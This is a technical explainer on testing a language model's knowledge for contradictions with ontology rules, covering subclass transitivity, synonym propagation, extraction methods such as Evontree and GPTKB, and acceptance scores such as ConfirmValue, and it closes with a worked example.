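# Checking a Language Model's Knowledge for Contradictions with Ontology Rules: Subclass Transitivity and Synonym Propagation

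## What it means for a model's facts to contradict each other

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Checking its knowledge for contradictions means collecting statements the model accepts, working out what else must be true if they are all true, and testing whether the model accepts that too. The statements here are simple ones about how concepts relate, such as that a muscle cell is a kind of cell, or that "myocyte" is another name for a muscle cell. The method for working out the consequences comes from ontology engineering. An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a domain, the relations between them, and the rules for inferring new statements from existing ones. Well-known biomedical ontologies include the Gene Ontology and the Foundational Model of Anatomy.

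A concept, or class, is a category such as cell. An instance is a single member of that category, such as one particular cell under a microscope. Ontologies usually store statements as triples of subject, relation and object. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) explain in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* that this format serves for both instances and concepts. For example, (Marie Curie, type, physicist) places a person in a class, while (physicist, subclass of, scientist) places one class inside another.

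Only two kinds of triple matter for the checks in question. A subclass statement claims that every A is a B. A synonym statement claims that two names stand for the same concept. Four names will do for an example: skeletal muscle fibre (the long cell that makes up the muscles attached to bones), muscle cell, myocyte (the technical word for muscle cell) and cell. Suppose a model accepts these three statements:

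1. (skeletal muscle fibre, subclass of, muscle cell)
2. (muscle cell, synonym of, myocyte)
3. (myocyte, subclass of, cell)

### The two rules and their closure

Subclass transitivity is the rule that a subclass of a subclass is a subclass:

$$(A, \text{subclass of}, B) \land (B, \text{subclass of}, C) \Rightarrow (A, \text{subclass of}, C)$$

Synonym propagation is the rule that a name inherits the superclasses of its synonym:

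$$(X, \text{synonym of}, Y) \land (Y, \text{subclass of}, Z) \Rightarrow (X, \text{subclass of}, Z)$$

In each rule, the statements to the left of the arrow are the premises and the one to the right is the conclusion. Both rules hold if a concept is treated as the set of its instances. If A lies inside B and B lies inside C, then A lies inside C. If two names refer to the same set, then whatever contains it under one name contains it under the other. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evontree*, apply exactly these two rules to the medical knowledge of language models, and the muscle fibre example follows one of theirs.

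Statements 2 and 3 yield (muscle cell, subclass of, cell) by synonym propagation. That conclusion and statement 1 yield (skeletal muscle fibre, subclass of, cell) by transitivity. After that, neither rule produces anything new. The five statements form the deductive closure of the original three under the two rules, which is the smallest set that contains the starting statements and every conclusion that follows from its members by the rules. The procedure always stops, because the rules introduce no new names and n names allow at most n² subclass triples (16 in this case).

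The closure omits one true statement, (skeletal muscle fibre, subclass of, myocyte). This statement must be true because muscle cells and myocytes are the same set. But synonym propagation gives a name the superclasses of its synonym and not the subclasses, so neither rule derives it. The closure is therefore smaller than the set of everything that logically follows, and a checker that uses only these two rules will miss some conflicts.

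### Where a contradiction comes from

The two rules alone can never produce a contradiction. They only add claims that one class is a subclass of another, and any set of such claims is consistent.

*Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. An interpretation assigns a set of things to every concept, and an ontology is satisfiable if at least one interpretation makes all its statements true. (Logicians call such an interpretation a "model" of the ontology, which is unrelated to a language model.) The ontology implies a statement if that statement is true in every interpretation that makes the ontology true. Any collection of subclass and synonym statements is satisfiable, however false the statements are, because an interpretation can assign the same set to every name. The subclass statements are then true because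 every set is a subset of itself, and the synonym statements are true because all the names refer to the same set. A language model could therefore accept that every cell is a muscle cell and that "myocyte" is a synonym of "virus" without any logical contradiction.

A contradiction requires some negative statement, and the simplest kind is a denial. Suppose the model accepts statements 1 to 3 but answers no when asked whether skeletal muscle fibre is a subclass of cell. The closure then contains a statement that the model has rejected. Tu and colleagues also describe this kind of conflict, between an explicit "is not a subclass of" triple and an inferred subclass triple. Denying that every skeletal muscle fibre is a cell is a fairly modest claim, since it means only that at least one of them isn't.

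Disjointness is a stronger claim, that nothing is both an A and a B. Suppose the model accepts that no cell is a tissue, but also accepts (skeletal muscle fibre, subclass of, tissue), a plausible mistake since muscle is a tissue. The closure already places skeletal muscle fibres among the cells, so each of them would have to be both a cell and a tissue. These claims are still satisfiable if no skeletal muscle fibres exist. *Declarative Evaluation of Ontologies with Rules*, by Seipel, Baumeister and Prätor, has the same situation in a toy ontology of printers, where a class of joint HP and Apple printers falls under two disjoint classes. Reasoning software concludes that the class is empty. To get an outright contradiction, the checker needs the extra premise that the class has members, which is easy to grant for muscle fibres.

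Subclasses also inherit disjointness. If every A is a B and nothing is both a B and a C, then nothing is both an A and a C. For example, if every skeletal muscle fibre is a cell and no cell is a tissue, then no skeletal muscle fibre is a tissue. With rules like this one, a checker can derive negative statements as well as positive ones. Wang and colleagues collected eleven such negative rules and two positive ones, and tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B could apply them to small ontologies supplied in the prompt. The models did well when the positive rules were enough and poorly when the answer depended on the negative ones, and adding instructions or worked examples helped little. Those models are now old, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test on a 2026 model. A checker doesn't need the language model for this step, though, because ordinary software can apply the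 rules without error.

The last option is a ban on cycles. The closure already contains (muscle cell, subclass of, cell), so adding (cell, subclass of, muscle cell) to the example makes each concept a subclass of the other, which means they are the same set. This is logically consistent, even though it is biologically wrong (a neuron is a cell but not a muscle cell). It becomes a contradiction only if the checker also has a rule that two different concepts can't be subclasses of each other. Seipel and colleagues count cycles among the anomalies that an ontology checker should report, with printer and personal printer as their example. The ban has to exempt synonyms, since muscle cell and myocyte are correctly subclasses of each other.

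### Missing, unconfirmed, denied

Whether a missing statement counts as a denial depends on which assumption one makes. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement missing from a knowledge base is false, while under the open-world assumption its truth is unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate this with a small knowledge base that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. The closed-world assumption implies that she was not an Australian citizen, while the open-world assumption leaves this unknown. The knowledge base also omits her French citizenship, so the closed-world assumption would wrongly imply that she was not a French citizen. The closed-world assumption suits a company's list of employees, but not large knowledge bases compiled from the web, which hold only a fraction of what is true.

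Statements from a language model also need the open-world reading. If a model's list of kinds of cell leaves out skeletal muscle fibres, the omission is not a denial. The partial completeness assumption, a popular compromise, doesn't help either. It holds that if a subject has at least one recorded object for a relation, it has no unrecorded ones. If a raw list gives muscle cell as the only superclass of skeletal muscle fibre, then "skeletal muscle fibre is a subclass of cell" is false under this assumption, even though transitivity requires it to be true.

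A language model, unlike a database, will respond to a direct question about a missing statement. The statement is accepted if the response affirms it, denied if the response rejects it, and unconfirmed if the response does neither firmly enough.

A contradiction occurs when the model accepts the premises but denies the conclusion. A gap occurs whenever the model accepts the premises but does not confirm the conclusion, so every contradiction is also a gap, though many gaps are not contradictions. If the model accepts statements 1 to 3 and answers "yes" to one phrasing of "is every skeletal muscle fibre a cell?" and "no" to another, a strict checker will leave the conclusion unconfirmed and report a gap.

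When a model's answers contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong. If the model fails to affirm a consequence of the facts it has accepted, but doesn't deny it, its knowledge is incomplete rather than inconsistent, because everything it has accepted may still be true.

### Consistency without truth

The check is attractive because it needs no answer key. An ordinary test of medical knowledge compares a model's answers with correct ones supplied by an expert, while this check compares the model's answers with each other. Someone who knows no biology can see that if a model answers "true" to statements 1 to 3 and "false" to the statement that skeletal muscle fibres are cells, at least one of the four answers is wrong. The rules don't identify which one, so systems such as BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers and revises those that clash, need further information to decide.

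Consistency doesn't show that a model's statements are true. Suppose a model accepts that every skeletal muscle fibre is a bacterium, that every bacterium is a virus, and that every skeletal muscle fibre is a virus. All three statements are false, yet together they satisfy transitivity. A consistency check only compares statements with each other, so it can't establish whether they match the world.

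A model can also easily satisfy a rule like transitivity by chance. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) treat each statement as either true or false and count the combinations that a rule allows. Transitivity involves three statements, which gives eight combinations, and it forbids only the one in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Truth values assigned by coin flips would therefore satisfy the rule seven times out of eight. By the paper's measure, the rule carries −log₂(7/8), or about 0.19 bits of information, compared with one bit for the requirement that a model accept exactly one of a statement and its negation.

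For that reason Richardson and colleagues score a model by how much of the possible improvement over chance it achieves. If p is the probability that the model satisfies the rule and p₀ the probability under coin flips, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

A model that satisfies transitivity with probability 0.95 thus scores (0.95 − 0.875) / 0.125 = 0.6. This correction accounts for chance, but a model that rejects every premise still gets a perfect score of 1 because it never breaks the rule. A low rate of contradictions therefore means little unless one also knows how often the model accepted the premises.

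### Where the idea came from

Ontology engineers developed these checks for ontologies that people write by hand. Gómez-Pérez worked on faults in taxonomies, and Preece and Shinghal worked on faults in sets of rules. Seipel and colleagues combined the two in short logic programs that compute all the indirect subclass links and then search for cycles, classes that lie beneath two disjoint classes, and redundant statements. If an ontology contains the statements "HP laser printers are HP printers" and "HP printers are HP products", then storing "HP laser printers are HP products" as well is redundant but harmless, because reasoning software would infer it anyway. A language model isn't guaranteed to make that inference, so the redundant statement is the one worth asking it about. Seipel and colleagues also noted that their checks don't determine whether an ontology matches its intended meaning,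 which takes a different method.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested models such as BERT by having them fill in blanks in sentences like "Dante was born in ___". It defines a model as knowing a triple if the model predicts the missing object correctly. The largest BERT model had the right answer among its top ten for 57.1% of a set of general questions, compared with 63.5% for a knowledge base compiled by a purpose-built extraction system. Because the definition tests each triple separately against an answer key, a model can "know" both premises of a rule without knowing the conclusion. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) argued that language models are unsuitable as substitutes for explicit knowledge bases, though they could do a lot to extend and curate them. Part of the difficulty for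 a checker is that a language model, unlike a knowledge base, doesn't come with a list of its statements.

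## Extracting statements and deciding which ones the model accepts

A checker therefore has to build the list itself. It first gets the model to generate statements (extraction), then asks the model whether each one is true (the acceptance test). The second step is necessary because a model may reject a statement it has just generated. A checker can avoid extraction by generating its questions from an existing reference graph, but then it covers only what somebody has already written down.

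### Growing trees from fifteen roots

Evontree, a system by Tu and colleagues, starts from 15 hand-picked root concepts: antibiotic, bacterium, cell, enzyme, fungus, hormone, tissue, vertebrate, virus, vitamin, chemical, organic chemical, inorganic chemical, infectious disease and non-infectious disease. For each root, Evontree prompts the model to act as a medical expert and generate "strict subclasses", each with a name, a description and some synonyms. It then repeats the prompt with each new subclass in place of the root until the tree has at least three levels. For example, "cell" might produce "muscle cell" with the synonym "myocyte", and "muscle cell" might then produce "skeletal muscle fibre". Evontree turns each link between a child and its parent into a subclass triple and each link between a name and its synonym into a synonym triple.

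Tu and colleagues worked with two models from 2024, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Med42-v2, a version of Llama 3 8B with further medical training. They report 95,814 synonym triples and 58,309 subclass triples, but don't state which model these counts describe. Two other language models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, rated 54.9% of the synonym triples and 47.8% of the subclass triples correct. These figures are approximate, since their ratings differed by 1.5 to 5.4 points on other triples from the same study. But roughly half of the generated triples were wrong, so a checker that treated them all as the model's knowledge would start from many false premises.

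The extraction also misses anything that doesn't fall under one of the 15 roots, and it doesn't link a concept generated under one parent to its other superclasses unless the concept also turns up elsewhere. A single request also returns only part of what a model can list. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush 100 times. The largest group of similar runs contained 52 runs, which returned about 21 triples each and 79 different triples in total. Some of the 79 were rewordings of each other, so the number of facts was lower. Even so, a checker that asks once and treats the answer as complete will miss much of what the model can list.

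### Crawling a whole knowledge base

Hu and colleagues built GPTKB, a knowledge base extracted entirely from a language model without a list of topics. Their program starts with one entity (Vannevar Bush), prompts the model for triples about it, and repeats this for each named entity that appears as an object in those triples. If an early answer mentions MIT, for example, the program then requests triples about MIT.

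In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-4.1 and followed links up to ten steps from the starting entity. The run took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. An automated check against web pages rated 75.5% of 1,000 sampled triples true and 19.5% false. Software then merged relations and classes with similar names, which reduced the number of classes from 220,000 to 32,000.

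Most of this material is irrelevant to checking subclass rules. The crawl queries the model about named entities such as people, films and companies, including what class each belongs to, but not about the classes themselves. As a result, the classes in the original GPTKB formed no connected hierarchy. Hu and colleagues built one afterwards by having the model propose a top level and then placing the existing classes beneath it, from the most general to the most specific. A judge model rated 64% of the resulting subclass links correct.

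The v1.5 crawl also identified entities by name alone, so it merged different things that shared a name and created two entries for one thing with two names. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) addresses this in GPTKB 2.0, which was built from GPT-5.1. Each entity has an identifier, a label, a description and a list of aliases. When a new name appears, the program retrieves the five existing entries with the most similar labels. It then prompts a model with these entries, their descriptions and the triple that contained the new name to determine whether the name belongs to one of them. For example, if "Munich" appears as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the triple gives the model enough context to distinguish it from the city. If none of the entries match, the new name gets a description, which the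 program compares with those of existing entries that have exactly the same label. This comparison helps with labels such as "Faculty of Law", which 309 separate entities share.

Each new entry is a possible match for later names, so these decisions depend on one another and the program can run only some of them in parallel. The construction took 70 days and 47.7 million calls to OpenAI's models, and cost $6,992. It produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. Human graders rated 94.5% of 200 sampled triples true, and a judge model rated 92.8% of 1,000 true.

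Part of this big apparent improvement on v1.5 comes from the information given to the judge model. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), which describes the public website, reports that the judge model's figure falls from 92.8% to 80.0% when it is given triples without the description of their subject. That is much closer to v1.5's 75.5%. Any acceptance test that presents bare names has the same problem, because the model has to guess which sense is meant.

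GPTKB 2.0 records synonyms as aliases, but about one in eleven of the sampled alias merges was wrong. The cheaper GPT-5-mini made the matching decisions, while GPT-5.1 supplied the facts and descriptions. A contradiction between an alias and a fact could therefore be a disagreement between the two models rather than an inconsistency within one model. The pipeline also does not arrange its 66,523 classes into a hierarchy, so a checker would need to obtain the subclass statements separately.

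### Placing concepts with yes/no questions

Funk, Hosemann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models*, went directly for the hierarchy. They gave GPT-3.5 a seed concept such as Animals, Diseases or Goats, and had a program repeat five steps for each concept C that it found:

1. Ask whether C has any generally accepted subcategories.
2. If so, ask for a list of the most important ones.
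3. Ask for a brief description of each.
4. Verify each candidate with further questions.
5. Find its place among all the concepts already in the hierarchy.

The listing step samples many answers to catch subcategories that a single answer would leave out. The program requests only the first token of a list (a token is a word or a piece of one) 100 times, with the randomness set high. It keeps the tokens that appear at least a minimum number of times, a cut-off set between 5 and 20 depending on the domain, and requests a full list beginning with each one. A low cut-off finds more concepts but also lets in more nonsense. For example, with a cut-off of 5, the goat hierarchy included "Coat color/pattern" as a kind of goat.

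Verification consists of four questions: whether the candidate is a subcategory or a specific instance, whether it is a subcategory or a part, whether it falls under the seed concept, and whether it falls under C. Each question targets a mistake that GPT-3.5 made. For example, it treated Scrabble, a particular game, as a subcategory of word games, and toes, which are parts of feet, as a subcategory of feet. It also often drifted out of the domain through a shortened name, so that trees led to apple and apple led to iPad. Similar mistakes probably account for some of the wrong triples in Evontree, whose extraction prompt guards against them only with the word "strict".

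The program could place a new concept by querying the model about every existing concept in both directions. For the plant hierarchy, which reached 1,385 concepts, this would have taken about 1.9 million questions. Funk and colleagues instead used an older algorithm from ontology engineering that starts at the top of the hierarchy and works down. If the model's answer is that whales are not fish, the program skips the questions about whether whales are sharks or salmon, because sharks and salmon are fish. A similar search from the bottom up finds the subconcepts. With this method, the plant hierarchy took about 41 prompts per concept and cost $12.45 in total. Across the nine domains, the average ranged from 22 to 50 prompts per concept.

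The algorithm asks fewer questions because it assumes transitivity, so the finished hierarchy can't be used to test whether the model's answers are transitive. If GPT-3.5 would have answered yes to whether whales are sharks but no to whether they are fish, the program would not have detected the contradiction. Funk and colleagues noticed that the model's answers weren't always transitive, but imposed the rule anyway because they wanted a usable hierarchy. A checker that borrows their method should keep the raw yes and no answers and ask some of the questions that the algorithm skips.

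The method also misses some concepts entirely. For example, it found the miniature Nubian goat but not the ordinary Nubian, which is arguably more important. The table lists the costs and the main omissions.

| Extraction | Model | Size | Cost | Main omissions for a subclass check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evontree | Llama 3 8B or Med42-v2 | 154,123 raw triples | About 712,000 scoring prompts | Concepts outside the 15 roots; additional superclasses |
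| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million triples | $14,136 and 18 days | Links between classes |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 with GPT-5-mini | 38.4 million triples | $6,992 and 70 days | Links between classes |
| Funk and colleagues, plants | GPT-3.5 | 1,385 concepts | $12.45 | Violations of transitivity; concepts never listed |

The figure for Evontree follows from the number of triples and the number of prompts per triple in its acceptance test, which is five for synonym triples and four for subclass triples.

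### ConfirmValue

Evontree's acceptance test asks the model whether a statement is true or false. Rather than take one generated answer at face value, Tu and colleagues compute a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers. They call this score ConfirmValue, and it uses perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For a text of n tokens to which the model assigned the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

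$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean that it found the text less likely. Let PPL_True be the perplexity of the answer "True" and PPL_False that of "False". Then

$$\text{ConfirmValue} = \frac{\text{sign}(\text{PPL}_{\text{False}} - \text{PPL}_{\text{True}})}{\min(\text{PPL}_{\text{True}}, \text{PPL}_{\text{False}})}$$

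The numerator is +1 if the model finds "True" the more likely answer and −1 if it finds "False" more likely.

The formula becomes much simpler if the answer is a single token. The perplexity is then 1/p, so the smaller perplexity belongs to the more probable answer, and dividing by it gives back that answer's probability:

$$\text{ConfirmValue} = \begin{cases} +\,p(\text{True}) & \text{if } p(\text{True}) > p(\text{False}) \\ -\,p(\text{False}) & \text{if } p(\text{False}) > p(\text{True}) \end{cases}$$

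The score is the larger of the two probabilities, made positive if "True" is more likely and negative if "False" is. The smaller probability affects only the sign. The more usual normalised probability, p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)), instead depends only on the ratio of the two.

| p(True) | p(False) | ConfirmValue | Normalised probability of True |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
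| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.49 | 0.49 |

The two measures disagree about the top two rows. ConfirmValue gives a fairly firm yes for 0.60 against 0.30 but almost nothing for 0.06 against 0.01, even though "True" is six times as likely as "False" in the second case. Which measure is more sensible depends on which responses made up the other 93% of the probability. If the model was likely to begin with "It depends", the low score is right. If it was likely to write "Yes" or "Correct", or to start explaining why the statement is true, the score is low only because the model favored a different answer format.

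The bottom two rows show a different problem. A tiny change in the probabilities moves the score from 0.49 to −0.49, so a near tie can look like a moderately firm yes or no. When the model puts almost all its probability on the two answers, no score can be much closer to zero than 0.5 or −0.5, so a threshold below 0.5 only checks which answer is more probable.

In practice the values differ again, because Tu and colleagues compute perplexity over all of "Answer: True" or "Answer: False", not just the last word. Suppose this span has three tokens, and the model gave probability 0.2 to "Answer" and 0.9 to the colon. The score for the top row becomes (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.60)^(1/3), or about 0.48, and the score for the row below it becomes (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.06)^(1/3), or about 0.22. The sign of the difference stays the same because both answers share the opening tokens, but a tenfold difference between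 the scores shrinks to about twofold. The score now also depends on the probability the model gave to the word "Answer" after that particular statement, which is unrelated to the statement's claim about muscle cells.

### Setting the threshold

A score needs a cut-off above which the statement counts as accepted. Tu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model and each prompt, using about 10,000 of the raw triples. For every triple they take the model's one-off answer, true or false, and treat it as the label to predict. They then try thresholds between 0 and 1. At each threshold, the true-positive rate is the share of triples labelled true that score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of triples labelled false that do. The best threshold is the one with the highest Youden index, a statistic from medical testing:

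$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

In an example with ten triples, the model answered "true" to five, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and "false" to the other five, with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.6 and −0.8.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5/5 | 3/5 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 5/5 | 2/5 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 0.8 |
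| 0.65 | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0.6 |

The procedure would pick 0.55, which loses one triple that the model called true but excludes everything that it called false.

The weakness of this procedure is that the labels record the model's answers, which nobody has checked for accuracy. If a model firmly believes that every bacterium is a virus, it will answer "true" and give the statement a high score, and the triple will count as a true positive. The threshold therefore reflects how well the model's scores agree with its own answers. This is defensible if the aim is only to find out what the model believes, but it doesn't show whether those beliefs are true.

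The two readings may also not differ enough to be informative. If the one-off answer is always the more probable of "True" and "False", every triple labelled true has a positive score and every triple labelled false has a negative one, so a threshold of zero separates them perfectly. A higher threshold can do better only if something else, such as random sampling, influences the one-off answer. The threshold then depends partly on the randomness of one draw per triple.

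Tu and colleagues wrote five wordings of the synonym question and four of the subclass question, and a triple counts as confirmed only if it passes the threshold on every wording. This guards against a model that accepts a triple because of a quirk in one wording, but it also leaves a triple unconfirmed if a single wording happens to score too low. The test doesn't distinguish denied triples from unconfirmed ones, since a score of −0.9 and a score just below the threshold both count as failures. To report contradictions as well as gaps, a checker could add a second test, such as requiring a strongly negative score on every wording.

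### How much the test improves the list

Of the 95,814 raw synonym triples, 30,532 passed the test, and the judges rated 87.5% of these correct. Of the 58,309 subclass triples, 24,276 passed, and the judges rated 72.6% of these correct. The test therefore removes many errors even though nobody tuned it using known correct answers, presumably because the model affirms true statements more consistently than false ones.

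If the judges' percentages hold for all the triples, the raw synonym list contained about 52,600 correct triples, of which only about 26,700 passed the test. The test thus kept 51% of the correct synonym triples and 9% of the incorrect ones, compared with 63% and 22% for subclass triples. The Youden index, calculated from the judges' ratings instead of the model's own answers, is therefore about 0.42 for synonyms and 0.41 for subclasses.

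The remaining errors matter more when a rule has two premises, because both must be correct. If errors were independent, two confirmed subclass triples would both be correct only 53% of the time (0.726 × 0.726), and a confirmed synonym triple and a confirmed subclass triple 64% of the time. Errors probably cluster around certain concepts, so the real figures may be better or worse for any particular set of triples. Confirmed premises can still be false, and Tu and colleagues add a further filter before deriving anything from them.

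These numbers also don't measure how readily the model accepts any statement, true or false, because the test uses only statements that the model itself proposed. A fairer test would mix in deliberately false ones, such as (cell, subclass of, muscle cell), and count how many the model accepts. All of these results come from 8-billion-parameter models from 2024, and there seems to be no published run of ConfirmValue on a 2026 model.

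### Other acceptance tests

Normalised probability is the easiest alternative, and it can solve some of the formatting problem by adding up the probabilities of different spellings. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) scores a yes/no question by dividing the total probability of four spellings of "yes" by that of four spellings of "no" and taking the logarithm. The score was tested with Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, on everyday subclass statements such as (bee, subclass of, insect), half true and half false. A randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 97% of the time. On a test of whether one word could replace another in a sentence, the figure was 86%. Everyday categories are easier than medical ones, so these results don't show that the score is better than ConfirmValue. Showing that would require a direct comparison on the same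 triples, and nobody seems to have published one.

Both scores require the model's token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Funk and colleagues couldn't get them for GPT-3.5, so they counted how often each answer came up. Repeated sampling works on any model that answers questions. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) includes a version of it as a baseline. The model gives one answer with the randomness turned off and then k more with it turned on, and the system keeps the original answer if at least half of the others agree with it. Otherwise it declines to answer.

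Sampling lets the checker read the answers. If 93 out of 100 responses begin with an explanation, the checker can read their conclusions, whereas ConfirmValue just records a low score. But sampling takes more compute, and its results are noisy. With ten samples, a statement that the model affirms 60% of the time would pass the "at least half" test with probability 0.83, and one that it affirms 40% of the time would still pass with probability 0.37. Statements near the threshold will therefore be accepted in some runs and rejected in others.

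A checker could also ask the model for its confidence in each statement and accept only those above a threshold. Hu and colleagues suggested this as a way to make the original GPTKB more accurate, but didn't try it. This method needs only one extra question and no access to probabilities. However, a stated confidence of 90% is generated text, and it means little until someone has checked how often statements rated 90% are correct.

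None of these scores is a reliable measure of truth. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compares several signals that might show whether a model's answer is correct, including the model's own perplexity. For Qwen-7B, a correct answer had lower perplexity than a wrong one 79% of the time. For OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, this happened 50% and 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. These results are for whole answers rather than verdicts on statements, so they don't carry over directly to ConfirmValue, but they do suggest that a test that works for one model may fail for another. When a second model scored OLMo's answers, correct answers had lower perplexity 67% to 81% of the time, depending on the second model. The second model's perplexity might help find errors, but it doesn't show which statements OLMo accepts.

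### When a model rejects what it generated

The difference between what a model generates and what it affirms is called the generator-validator gap. In a subclass example from Rodriguez and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet the model answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. Conversely, it affirmed that a poodle is a mammal, although "mammal" was a fairly unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of".

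To measure the gap, they scored each pair of words for generation and for validation, then correlated the two scores. For subclass pairs the correlation was 0.76, but much of this arose because true pairs tend to score high on both and false pairs low on both. The correlation was only 0.55 among the true pairs alone and 0.45 among the false pairs. For word substitution, the overall correlation was 0.58. How readily a model produces a statement is therefore a rather poor guide to how firmly it affirms that statement.

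*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that part of the gap is harmless. In its example, a question asks for the name of a sudden blockage in the heart's blood supply. "Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" are equally good answers, but a model will usually generate "heart attack" because it is the more common term. A low probability of generating the technical term doesn't mean that the model rejects it. This matters for synonyms in particular, since one name is often much rarer than the other.

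Their remedy is to compare two probabilities. One is the probability p_G that the model gives an answer y when asked for a correct answer, and the other is the probability p_G′ that it gives y when asked for an incorrect one. Suppose an idealised speaker thinks y is correct with probability p_V, and never knowingly gives an answer of the wrong kind. Then p_G equals p_V times the average chance that the speaker would choose y when y is correct. Likewise, p_G′ equals (1 − p_V) times the average chance of choosing y when y is incorrect. Dividing one by the other gives

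$$\frac{p_V}{1 - p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}} \cdot r$$

where r is the ratio of the two average chances, with the incorrect case on top. If a word is equally common in both settings, r is 1 and its frequency cancels out. Say the model generates "heart attack" with probability 0.60 when asked for a correct answer and 0.006 when asked for an incorrect one, while the figures for "myocardial infarction" are 0.02 and 0.0002. The raw probabilities differ by a factor of 30, but both ratios are 100, so the model should affirm both names with probability 0.99. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models are not idealised speakers, and that asking for wrong answers is an unusual request that may not work well with small models.

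The rest of the gap seems to come from how models learn. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise each fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the fact collapsed, while their ability to recognise it declined more slowly. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real data. They could often recognise correct basketball scores or share prices from years for which they couldn't produce the figures. *UQ* (2025) reports a related result, that as models improve, their ability to judge answers to difficult questions grows faster than their ability to answer them.

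A list made by extraction will therefore omit statements that the model would accept if asked, especially about obscure concepts. This is a good reason for a checker to ask the model directly about a derived conclusion instead of looking for it in the list. Davidson and colleagues also took a precaution that Evontree lacks, pairing each correct statement with a corrupted one and giving credit for rejecting the corrupted one, so that a model that always answers yes would score no better than chance.

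Training can reduce the gap, but it sometimes makes the model less accurate. *RankAlign* adjusts a model so that its verdicts rank statements in the same order as its generation probabilities. For Gemma-2-2B, this raised the correlation on subclass pairs from 0.76 to 0.94, but the share of comparisons in which a true pair outscored a false one fell from 97% to 93.5%. On word substitution the correlation also rose, but the generation probabilities became much worse at picking out correct substitutes. A later method by Rodriguez and colleagues instead trains the generation probabilities to match the verdicts. They report that it preserved the quality of the verdicts on all three of their tasks, including taxonomic knowledge.

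Another of Davidson and colleagues' results affects the acceptance test. When they replaced a fact in the training data with a new version, the models switched to generating the new answer but still affirmed the old one too. Something similar could happen with classifications that have changed. Biologists used to class fungi as plants, so a model trained on both old and new textbooks might accept both that fungi are plants and that they form their own kingdom. Subclass transitivity and synonym propagation wouldn't detect the conflict unless the checker also had a statement that the two kingdoms are disjoint.

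## Checking subclass transitivity

Once a checker knows which subclass statements a model accepts, it can test the first of the two rules as follows:

1. Build a graph with one node for each concept and an arrow from A to B for each accepted statement (A, subclass of, B).
2. List the two-step chains, which are the pairs of arrows in which the second begins where the first ends.
3. From each chain A → B → C, derive the conclusion (A, subclass of, C).
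4. Ask the model about every conclusion it hasn't judged yet, using the same acceptance test as for the premises.
5. Sort the conclusions into accepted, denied and unconfirmed, and flag the contradictions and gaps.
6. Add the accepted conclusions to the graph as new arrows, and repeat from step 2 until no new chains appear.

### A worked example

This example uses six concepts: slow-twitch fibre (a skeletal muscle fibre built for endurance), skeletal muscle fibre, muscle cell, motor neuron (a nerve cell that controls muscles), neuron and cell. If the model accepts five statements, giving the arrows slow-twitch fibre → skeletal muscle fibre → muscle cell → cell and motor neuron → neuron → cell, the first round finds three chains and the second finds one more. The answers in the table are invented.

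| Round | Chain | Conclusion to ask about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow-twitch fibre → skeletal muscle fibre → muscle cell | Slow-twitch fibres are muscle cells | Accepted |
| 1 | skeletal muscle fibre → muscle cell → cell | Skeletal muscle fibres are cells | Denied |
| 1 | motor neuron → neuron → cell | Motor neurons are cells | Unconfirmed |
| 2 | slow-twitch fibre → muscle cell → cell | Slow-twitch fibres are cells | Accepted |

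The fourth chain exists only because the model accepted the first conclusion, which became a new arrow. The same conclusion would also follow from "slow-twitch fibres are skeletal muscle fibres" and "skeletal muscle fibres are cells", but the model denied the second, so that chain doesn't count. The check has found one contradiction and two gaps (the contradiction is also a gap).

The checker tests nine statements, of which five are premises and four are conclusions. Testing every ordered pair of different concepts would require 30 statements. With four wordings per statement, as in Evontree, the nine statements become 36 prompts.

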